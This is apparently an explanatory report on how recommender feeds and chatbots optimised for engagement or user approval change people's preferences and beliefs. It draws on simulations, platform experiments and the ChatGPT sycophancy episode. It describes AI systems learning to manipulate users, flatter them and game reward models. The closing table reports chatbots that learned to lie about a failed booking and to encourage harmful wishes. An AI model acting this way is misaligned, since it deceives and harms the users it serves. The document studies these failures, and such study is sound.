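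Initial reward counts only what the user wanted at the start. The system then seems to have no reason to change her, but it also has no reason to respect changes she makes herself. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a user who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting a feed that suited her old tastes. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would convert him again if he changed his mind.

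Initial reward can also create a reason to change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man, also called Derek, has a great ambition to be a poet but won't pursue it without encouragement. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will encourage him, and he will become a poet and hate it. The assistant will still keep him at it, because only his initial preferences count. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had left him alone. Privileged reward does too if the designer chooses to serve the ambitious Derek's preferences.

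The remaining option is to restrict the system's influence directly. Constrained real-time reward rules out every policy that changes the path of the user's state, and in most of the examples the only policy left is to do nothing. That would make little sense for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. ParetoUD ("UD" stands for unambiguous desirability) is less strict and allows any influence that leaves every possible version of the user at least as well off by that version's own judgement. But one version's objection is enough to block an action. The original Bob objects to conspiracy theories and the tired Diana objects to exercise, so the system has to leave both of them alone.

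One example can show that an objective fails in some cases, but not that it fails often. Few people end up in Derek's position because of their feeds, and an objective that gives bad results in his case might work well for choosing videos. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They note that people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it, and they think AI systems may be able to make similarly acceptable compromises.

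### What simulated systems learn to do

The theory describes only what the best policy would be, so researchers have used simulated users to test whether learning systems discover it. Kasirzadeh and Evans had a Q-learning system make 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Studies of social media had found that seeing a lot of content from the opposing side can make people more partisan, so in the simulation each opposing post raised a partisan user's chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to 75%.

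If this user saw only left-wing posts, she would click on about 30 × 0.4 = 12 of them. If she instead saw right-wing posts first, and eight were enough to bring her to the limit, she would click on about one of the eight and then on about 22 × 0.75 = 16.5 of the remaining posts.

The system learned this strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts to identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, the kind of posts they already liked.

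Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to whichever source had done best, and it earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a much less manipulative one was almost as good. But the result also supports the objection that a system gains little from changing people compared with finding out what they like. If the gain is that small, a company that knew its system had a manipulative policy could give it up and lose few clicks.

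Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service that tried to predict which articles people would click on. Showing an article always increased interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training, which selects the best learners, made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Because the simulation had these changes built in, the experiment could test only whether selection made them larger. Selection did so only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Among weaker learners, it was associated with smaller changes, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its task before it can gain by changing its users.

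The researchers also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners among separate groups of users so that no learner benefits from the changes it made. This worked in the cooperation game but not in the news service.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues asked whether a company could predict preference shifts before releasing a recommender. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to estimate how preferences would develop under a new system. They also trained recommenders with a penalty for straying from users' initial preferences and from the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations. In effect, the penalised systems had to choose items that users would also have valued if the recommender had not changed their preferences.

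The table gives the average total scores over a session when the researchers had full knowledge of how their simulated users worked.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

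Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement by changing users' tastes so that their choices were easy to predict. Judged by the users' original tastes, those choices had slightly negative value. The penalty largely corrected this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a drop of about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight.

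With real people, a company would have to rely on the trained model's estimates. In the simulation, the model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's combined score on the three measures. When both training and evaluation relied on the model, the estimate was 7.17 and the true score was 3.36. A company that used such a model as a safety check could therefore underestimate the harm from the systems that most needed checking.

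### How far the assumptions hold

In all these simulations, the system could find a way to increase its reward by changing its users if it searched well enough. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately chose a form of Q-learning that is mathematically guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Large platforms use versions based on neural networks, which have no such guarantee. To learn that converting Bob increases its reward, a system has to keep showing conspiracy theories to people who dislike them, even though this lowers its reward at first. *RecoMind* (2025), which presents a method for bringing reinforcement learning to large recommenders, calls the transition "costly, risky, and resource-intensive" and introduces mechanisms to make exploration possible at that scale.

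On the other hand, platforms constantly vary what they show. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix that made certain categories of title more prominent for five weeks in eight groups of about a million users each. The changes were about as large as those in the company's routine tests, so a learning system at Netflix would have plenty of variation to learn from. But the experiment tested how recommendations affect what people choose, not whether their tastes change.

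A recommender can also learn from a change in behaviour that someone else causes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender adjusted their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that a recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. But the study measured the system adapting to its users and did not establish that their preferences had changed. It suggests that such campaigns can uncover tastes people already had.

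Many recommenders may not optimise over a long enough period for the argument to apply in full. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that companies commonly train a model to predict whether a user will engage briefly with an item, and then show the items most likely to get that engagement. This is closer to the clickbait example than to Bob's. But the paper also describes a system that optimises for the longer term by predicting how strong a listening habit a user will form with each item. Its designers started from the hypothesis that recommendations satisfy people in the long run largely by helping them form such habits. The influence is therefore part of the design, and the system does not need exploration to discover that habits increase its reward.

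Preferences must also change fast enough for the system to learn what changed them. A simulated partisan changes within a session of 30 posts, but a real person's politics may take years to change, and many things besides her feed affect them. Suppose people click on 10% of a certain kind of post, and seeing an earlier post raises this to 11%. An experimenter would need about 14,000 observations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the earlier post raised the rate only to 10.01%, she would need about 140 million in each group. The largest platforms have that much data, and they can pool it across similar posts. But they would also have to connect each click with something the user saw weeks or months earlier, which a system that looks ahead only to the end of a session does not do.

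The weakest assumption is that simulated users resemble real ones. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users adopted whatever preferences suited what they expected to see, and the researchers chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who respond to what the feed does. Opinions run from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). A user who starts at −1, sees only articles in favour and always clicks ends up between the two positions. If her original opinion keeps 60% of the weight, for example, she settles at 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2. But if she clicks less and less, she returns to −1, and if she adjusts her clicking as she goes, she can keep the change within a limit she has set herself.

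This is also theory, and it requires people to notice that their opinions are changing. The converted Bob would not want to prevent that change. Researchers could test whether a recommender's longer horizon changes real people's tastes by randomly assigning people to a long-horizon or a one-step recommender for several months, then giving everyone the same feed and comparing what they choose.

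## Recommendation feeds: what ranking for engagement does to people

The simulated recommenders were rewarded for one kind of response, usually a click. A real feed orders posts by a score that combines predictions of many reactions, and the company that runs it decides how much each reaction counts. Companies and independent researchers have changed the ranking for some users and not others, which makes it possible to test whether the ranking changes users.

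### How a platform ranks posts

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, describes the usual steps. Software gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and pages, and a simple model narrows them down to about 500. Other models then predict how she will react to each one, for instance whether she will click on it or scroll past. A formula combines these predictions into a single score for each post, and the highest-scoring posts go to the top.

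The formula is typically a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Suppose post A is a photograph of a friend's dog, and the user has a 0.10 chance of liking it and a 0.01 chance of commenting. Post B is about an argument on the local council, and her chances are 0.04 and 0.03. If likes and comments count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.19, so B ranks first. The order flips once a comment is worth more than three likes, so a company can fill a feed with arguments even if nobody there intended to.

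X published the weights behind its "For You" feed in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular user will react, not the number of reactions the post has already received. Many people missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare reactions need large weights to make any difference to the score. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the user will report the post lowers its score by about 0.023, roughly half of what a 10% chance of a like adds. X keeps changing the weights, and by December the weight for a like was 0.708, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

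Some of the predictions are about things people do without really deciding to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that an earlier version of the formula did not seem to count how long a user would pause over a post. It describes the omission as a good thing, because people can't help staring at trashy content they would never share. The 2026 formula does count pauses, at 0.004 points per predicted second, so a predicted one-minute pause adds as much to a post's score as a 48% chance of a like.

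Former platform employees and researchers writing in Lawfare object that engagement alone is a poor description of these systems, since a company that wants to last has to keep its platform healthy. Meta, for example, surveys people about whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to make predictions about other posts. But engagement is still the main factor in ranking. Cunningham (2023) explains in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms rely on it because, in their experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on the platform and are more likely to keep coming back than people with chronological feeds.

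### Facebook changes its weights

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would prioritize posts that start conversations between people. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) presented this as a return to the company's original purpose. Internal documents later made public through the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed a second motive. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually leave.

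*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported the new point values: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. With a weight of 30 for comments, the council row in the example above would outscore the dog, 0.94 to 0.40.

Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook settled on these weights in little more than a month. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also looked at experiments in which some people's posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used them to predict how many more posts those people would write. So although the formula scored only a user's reactions to the post in front of them, its weights partly reflected how much each reaction would change the behaviour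 of the person who received it. Lindström and colleagues measured much the same effect when they found that people post sooner after getting more likes.

The change worked by the company's own measures, as more people used Facebook each day and the number of comments fell more slowly. But when its data scientists surveyed users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse. According to an internal memo from November 2018, links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and the same was true of many other publishers.

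Publishers and politicians said the new ranking favoured divisive and negative posts. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that divisive posts were doing best. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative, and Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. None of these people were neutral, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic and politicians might well prefer to blame an algorithm for a nasty campaign. There was also no comparison group, and Spanish politics was bitter at the time because of the conflict over Catalonia. Still, Facebook's data scientists concluded from their own data that the weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices.

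If they were right, the ranking steered the people who write posts, and readers got angrier feeds whether or not their own tastes had changed. Facebook later undid parts of it. In spring 2020 it reduced a boost for posts about politics and health that were likely to be reshared in long chains, though Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend this to other topics if it reduced interactions. The company had given emoji reactions, including "angry", five times the weight of a like. Nieman Lab (2021) explained that this was because they were a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression. Facebook cut the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero.

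### Ranking for later use, and what users learn

A system can also use reinforcement learning to account for later use directly, by adding to each post's score an estimate of how the post will affect the user's future engagement. Suppose the council row scores 0.19 today but lowers the chance that she opens the app tomorrow by one percentage point, and a day's visit is worth 10 points. The expected loss is 0.10, so the council row's score drops to 0.09 and the dog ranks first with 0.15.

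Platforms have published methods for building such systems, as in *RecoMind* and *Impatient Bandits*, but a rise in long-term use doesn't by itself show that users have changed.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how Google's researchers measured the change in users, though for ads on its search page and not for a feed. Showing more ads affects the number of clicks in two ways, because people have more to click on and they gradually learn whether clicking is worthwhile. To separate the two effects, the researchers showed two groups different ads for about three months and then showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicking after that had to come from what people had learned earlier. To follow the learning as it happened, they also compared people who had been seeing the new ads for weeks with people who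 saw them for a single day.

People became more willing to click on ads after seeing relevant ones that led to good pages, and learned to ignore ads after seeing poor ones. In ten trials of different changes, this willingness shifted gradually and then levelled off. The effect was strong on smartphones, where Google later cut the number of ads by about half over two years. Google had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for an ad's later effect on users.

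This is direct evidence that what a system shows people changes how they respond to it months later, and that a company can include this effect in what it maximises. The direction of the effect is mostly reassuring, since users seem to have learned something true about the ads and Google did better by showing fewer of them. The learned effects were also usually much smaller than the immediate ones. However, willingness to click on ads is very different from a political opinion, and showing fewer ads may not always help. For example, Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What people really think about search engine ads* describes an experiment in which people who saw fewer ads at the top of their search results gradually used the search engine less.

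### What people see and how long they stay

Most experiments on feeds compare algorithmic ranking with a *chronological feed*, which shows the newest posts first. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, so Facebook's ranking had evidently been limiting content from untrustworthy sources while promoting uncivil content.

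*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that several hundred Americans would see in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average. Posts from political activists appeared there 27% more often, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. The algorithm also showed conservative posts about 20% more often and liberal ones about 3% more often.

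People do not always prefer the posts they engage with most. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and asked users about the posts in each. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with users' existing views.

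There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see, and that engagement ranking keeps them on a platform longer than a chronological feed does. But platforms may not have found the ranking that keeps people longest. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), less divisive versions of the feed reduced use of Facebook by 22 seconds a day and of Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds.

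### What people believe

Evidence that ranking changes opinions is weaker. Many experiments measure *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect of chronological feeds on polarisation or other political attitudes. Their study was large enough to detect changes in polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

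Critics of the study doubt that it shows much about the total effect of social media. Participants answered the survey questions on polarisation after an average of about six weeks, and their friends and families kept their old feeds. The baseline was Facebook in late 2020, after the company had removed some of the boost for political reshares. Participants had also used the algorithmic feed for years before the study, and its effects might persist after they stopped using it.

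Gauthier and colleagues could examine this last possibility because X let its users choose between the two kinds of feed. They randomly assigned 4,965 active users to one or the other for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so for them the experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm on. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

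| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (could be chance) |

An effect of 0.12 SD would put the average person ahead of about 55% of the comparison group. Among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, for example, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents.

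Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. If this explanation is right, the Facebook experiment found no effect because it removed the algorithm after people had already followed the accounts it showed them. But people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and may have differed in less visible ways, such as how much they like to be in control. Adjusting for age and education did not explain the difference in results, though the researchers could not rule out other traits. The result for switching the algorithm on also comes from only about 1,200 people on one platform in one summer.

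The result also doesn't specifically support Russell's explanation. Opinions moved toward the content people saw, which ordinary persuasion would explain, and none of these experiments measured whether people's clicks became easier to predict.

Other researchers have used browser extensions to reorder posts before users see them. Piccardi and others (2025) moved posts expressing partisan hostility down people's X feeds for ten days. According to Stray and colleagues, this narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues then tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankings moved up posts that showed compassion or reasoning, one added news from reliable sources, and another replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans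 and Democrats were likely to find valuable.

Taken together, the new rankings reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap in feelings shrank by 1.5 points, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. This effect is small, but it equals two and a half years of the rise in polarisation in the United States, which has been about 0.6 points a year. The effects were clearest for the ranking that added news and one that also moved insults and outrage down. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the rankings that added news or challenged their stereotypes.

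This experiment and the Facebook study can both be right, because 0.027 SD is just below the smallest effect Guess and colleagues could detect. Together, they show that a few months of a different feed does not greatly change how most people feel about the other party. Views on particular issues seem to move more easily than party loyalties, as they did on X.

A feed can also change what people believe about each other. Someone whose feed is full of angry posts may keep their own opinions but come to think that everyone else is angry. In an experiment on the social network Bluesky, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) found that a ranking designed to counter the prominence of extreme views gave users a more accurate idea of social norms, and they enjoyed the platform just as much.

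### Whether people choose extreme content themselves

Researchers also audit feeds' recommendations, either by having automated accounts follow them or by examining records of what real people watched. Gauthier and colleagues cite several audits of YouTube and Google Search that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what agrees with them. Stray and colleagues cite studies in which few people saw much misleading or untrustworthy content. Researchers often conclude that people who watch extreme material mostly sought it out through searches and subscriptions.

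For the average user, this is good evidence against the popular story that recommendations drag people step by step towards extremism. But an automated account has no preferences that a feed could change, so it can reveal only what the system would show, not how that would change what a person wants. Studies that use records of real viewing usually treat a subscription as the user's own choice, but the experiment on X suggests that it is partly a result of earlier recommendations. Among people who had been using chronological feeds, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Presumably about two-thirds of the followers in the group that switched would have followed one anyway, but an audit that began at that point would attribute every follow to the user's own choice.

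Averages can also hide effects on a small group of people. If a feed radicalised one user in a thousand, an experiment with 5,000 people would include about five such users, split between its two groups, which is too few to noticeably change any survey average. On a platform with a billion users, the same rate would mean a million people radicalised.

### What experiments on individuals can't detect

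An experiment that changes one person's feed leaves the rest of the platform as it was, so it can miss effects that reach everyone. Suppose a new ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, and this makes everybody 5 points more hostile to the other party. People with the old ranking also see the angrier posts, or hear about them from friends and newspapers. Hostility rises equally in both groups, so the experiment measures an effect of zero. This kind of experiment would miss an effect like the Polish party's change of tone.

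Ranking could affect people much more than the experiments suggest. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation further if a whole platform adopted them, because writers would then have a reason to be more constructive. Their browser extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people read their feeds on phones.

Small effects might not build up over the years. In Google's experiments, people's willingness to click levelled off within months, and Stray and colleagues believe that six months was long enough for their participants to settle into new habits. They base this on what companies have seen when they change their products, though, and political attitudes may settle much more slowly.

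Long-run trends also give reason to doubt that the undetected part is enormous. Affective polarisation in the United States has been rising for four decades, since before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and in several other countries it has not risen at all. Feeds are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the long-run increase, although they could have added to it since they appeared.

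## Chatbots trained on users' approval and engagement

A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot writes a new reply every time. It can adjust its facts, tone and advice to each user, so training can shape it to please people in many more ways. Chatbot companies can also see how users react to each reply, and some have trained their models on those reactions.

### How a reaction becomes training

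Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press on a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million replies from real conversations, a tenth of which had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give one. They then used its predictions to train new versions of the chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies, and training made it more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring one. The training also rewarded helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

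In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. With the smaller weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. The chatbot became more cheerful but began saying goodbye too often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said it turn after turn to people who had not finished talking.

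A user's weaknesses can affect this training loop at several points. She usually reacts to a reply before she can know whether its advice was good. She can't penalise mistakes she doesn't notice, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom like a refusal. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, often in emotional conversations, yet these few reactions affect how the chatbot talks to everybody. Conversations with the new version can then supply the next round of training data. If some users have come to expect flattery by then, and others have left because they disliked it, the next reward model will learn from those who stayed.

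### Meta's characters

Meta runs a larger loop for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, developed with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. From these choices, a reward model learned to give each reply a score, such that:

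probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability is 73%.

Other models predicted whether real users would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, react to it with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. Meta used only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up, and only to help choose which replies the next version should imitate. It did not use them as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because Nie and colleagues had found them easy to exploit. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, and give it at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. Training on this signal can therefore encourage *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

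Meta tested each release for a week on randomly chosen users and measured engagement in two ways. *Breadth* is the average share of days on which people used the characters, including people who never did. *Depth* is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them. Suppose one person chats every day of the week and sends 100 messages, another chats on three days and sends 20, and two others never chat. Breadth is 10 of the four people's combined 28 days, or 36%, and depth is 120 ÷ 2 = 60 messages. If the lighter user stopped chatting, breadth would fall to 25% but depth would rise to 100, so a rise in depth alone can mean that a chatbot has driven people away.

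The table shows how each measure changed from the model then in use. The last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old one's, on prompts from real users and from Meta's internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, user traffic | Preferred, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (could be chance) | +3.5% (could be chance) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
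| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% (could be chance) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (could be chance) | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (could be chance) | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions raised both measures, although their own estimate for version 8's breadth is slightly negative. If the changes in depth had lasted and compounded across versions, depth would have risen by about three-quarters in total. A one-week test can't show whether the changes lasted, since people may chat more with a new version just because it is new.

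Version 12 *overfitted* its reward model, meaning it learned to write replies that scored well for reasons that did not carry over to real use. It had the highest score of any release on user traffic, but it did badly on internal traffic and users engaged less deeply. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign. The evidence for this threshold is thin, because version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The gap between scores on user and internal traffic distinguishes the failure more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other release, though a single failure is weak evidence for a rule.

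None of the published metrics measures whether users were better off. Meta filtered out unsafe prompts and replies, and it tracked whether characters followed their instructions, refused harmless requests or sounded preachy. It also tracked the share of the chatbot's replies with positive sentiment, which rose from 47% to 63% over the first eight versions but doesn't measure the user's mood.

The rise in depth was not reward hacking by Meta's standard, because the company wanted engagement. Version 12's inflated scores and Meta AI's needless goodbyes were unintended ways of scoring well. A company has good reason to get rid of these tricks, since they make its product worse or drive people away. It has much less reason to act if a chatbot keeps people talking for longer than is good for them, because every number it tracks will look good.

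### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI did not want the flattery that led it to withdraw its April 2025 update, and its published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including the extra reward from users' ratings and better use of feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

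A reward can lose influence in this way without anyone intending it. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on the main signal alone. If the total is 60% main signal and 40% users' ratings, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.68, although the main signal still favours honesty just as much.

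Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead based on its A/B test. The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

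OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and did not report a test of the other changes without the users' ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but not with influence that makes people more satisfied in the long run by changing what they want, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

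### Where sycophancy comes from

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from real people's ratings. The researchers trained versions of a small open model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbots' replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people, from 52 countries, talked to the trained versions and the original without knowing which was which.

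People rated the trained versions 4 to 6 points higher out of 100. An AI grader scored the chatbots' replies for several traits on scales from 1 to 10. Training increased sycophancy by 0.5 points and the tendency to act like a friend by 0.6, and it made replies longer and more specific. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. On these figures, the added sycophancy accounts for about one point of the increase in ratings, and the added specificity for about two. Training made the chatbot more flattering, but people seem to have liked it more mainly for other reasons.

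Agreement is not always sycophantic, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore assessed whether users' claims were correct when they studied three collections of human ratings that researchers use to train chatbots. For each collection, they calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection by the AI company Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement was in cases where the user was right. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the preference for agreement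 depends greatly on whom researchers ask and how.

These results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots flatter because people generally reward flattery. The researchers work at Meta, which trains chatbots on such data and might welcome this conclusion, but two further AI graders gave the same overall pattern. However, the researchers did not train any models on the three collections, and a weak preference in the data can have a stronger effect after training. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, excluding ties. A reward model might learn to score agreeable replies slightly higher. If two replies were otherwise equal, training that picks the higher-scoring reply would then choose the agreeable one every time, rather than 59% of the time.

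Companies also use AI models instead of people to judge replies, and the instructions given to these models can accidentally introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause this, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had an AI model write marking criteria for each. The criteria for "social harmony" favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on criteria like these, a small model agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that favoured the opposite values. Values chosen at random had no consistent effect.

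The largest effect in the study came without any training, from giving 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before her message. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were evidently responding to the match between the profile and the message. The profiles and messages were artificial, and real memories are messier, so the effect on actual users could be smaller or larger. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse.

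Training a chatbot to be warmer can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user's message stated a belief. A company could therefore make its chatbot more sycophantic while trying only to make it kinder.

### Singling out users who can be exploited

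It is worse for a chatbot to harm the few users who will reward that behaviour than to flatter everybody a little. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested in four settings whether a chatbot would learn to harm such users. Companies were then showing more interest in training on users' thumbs-up ratings. The researchers started with a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on those ratings.

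| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking, or talk them out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

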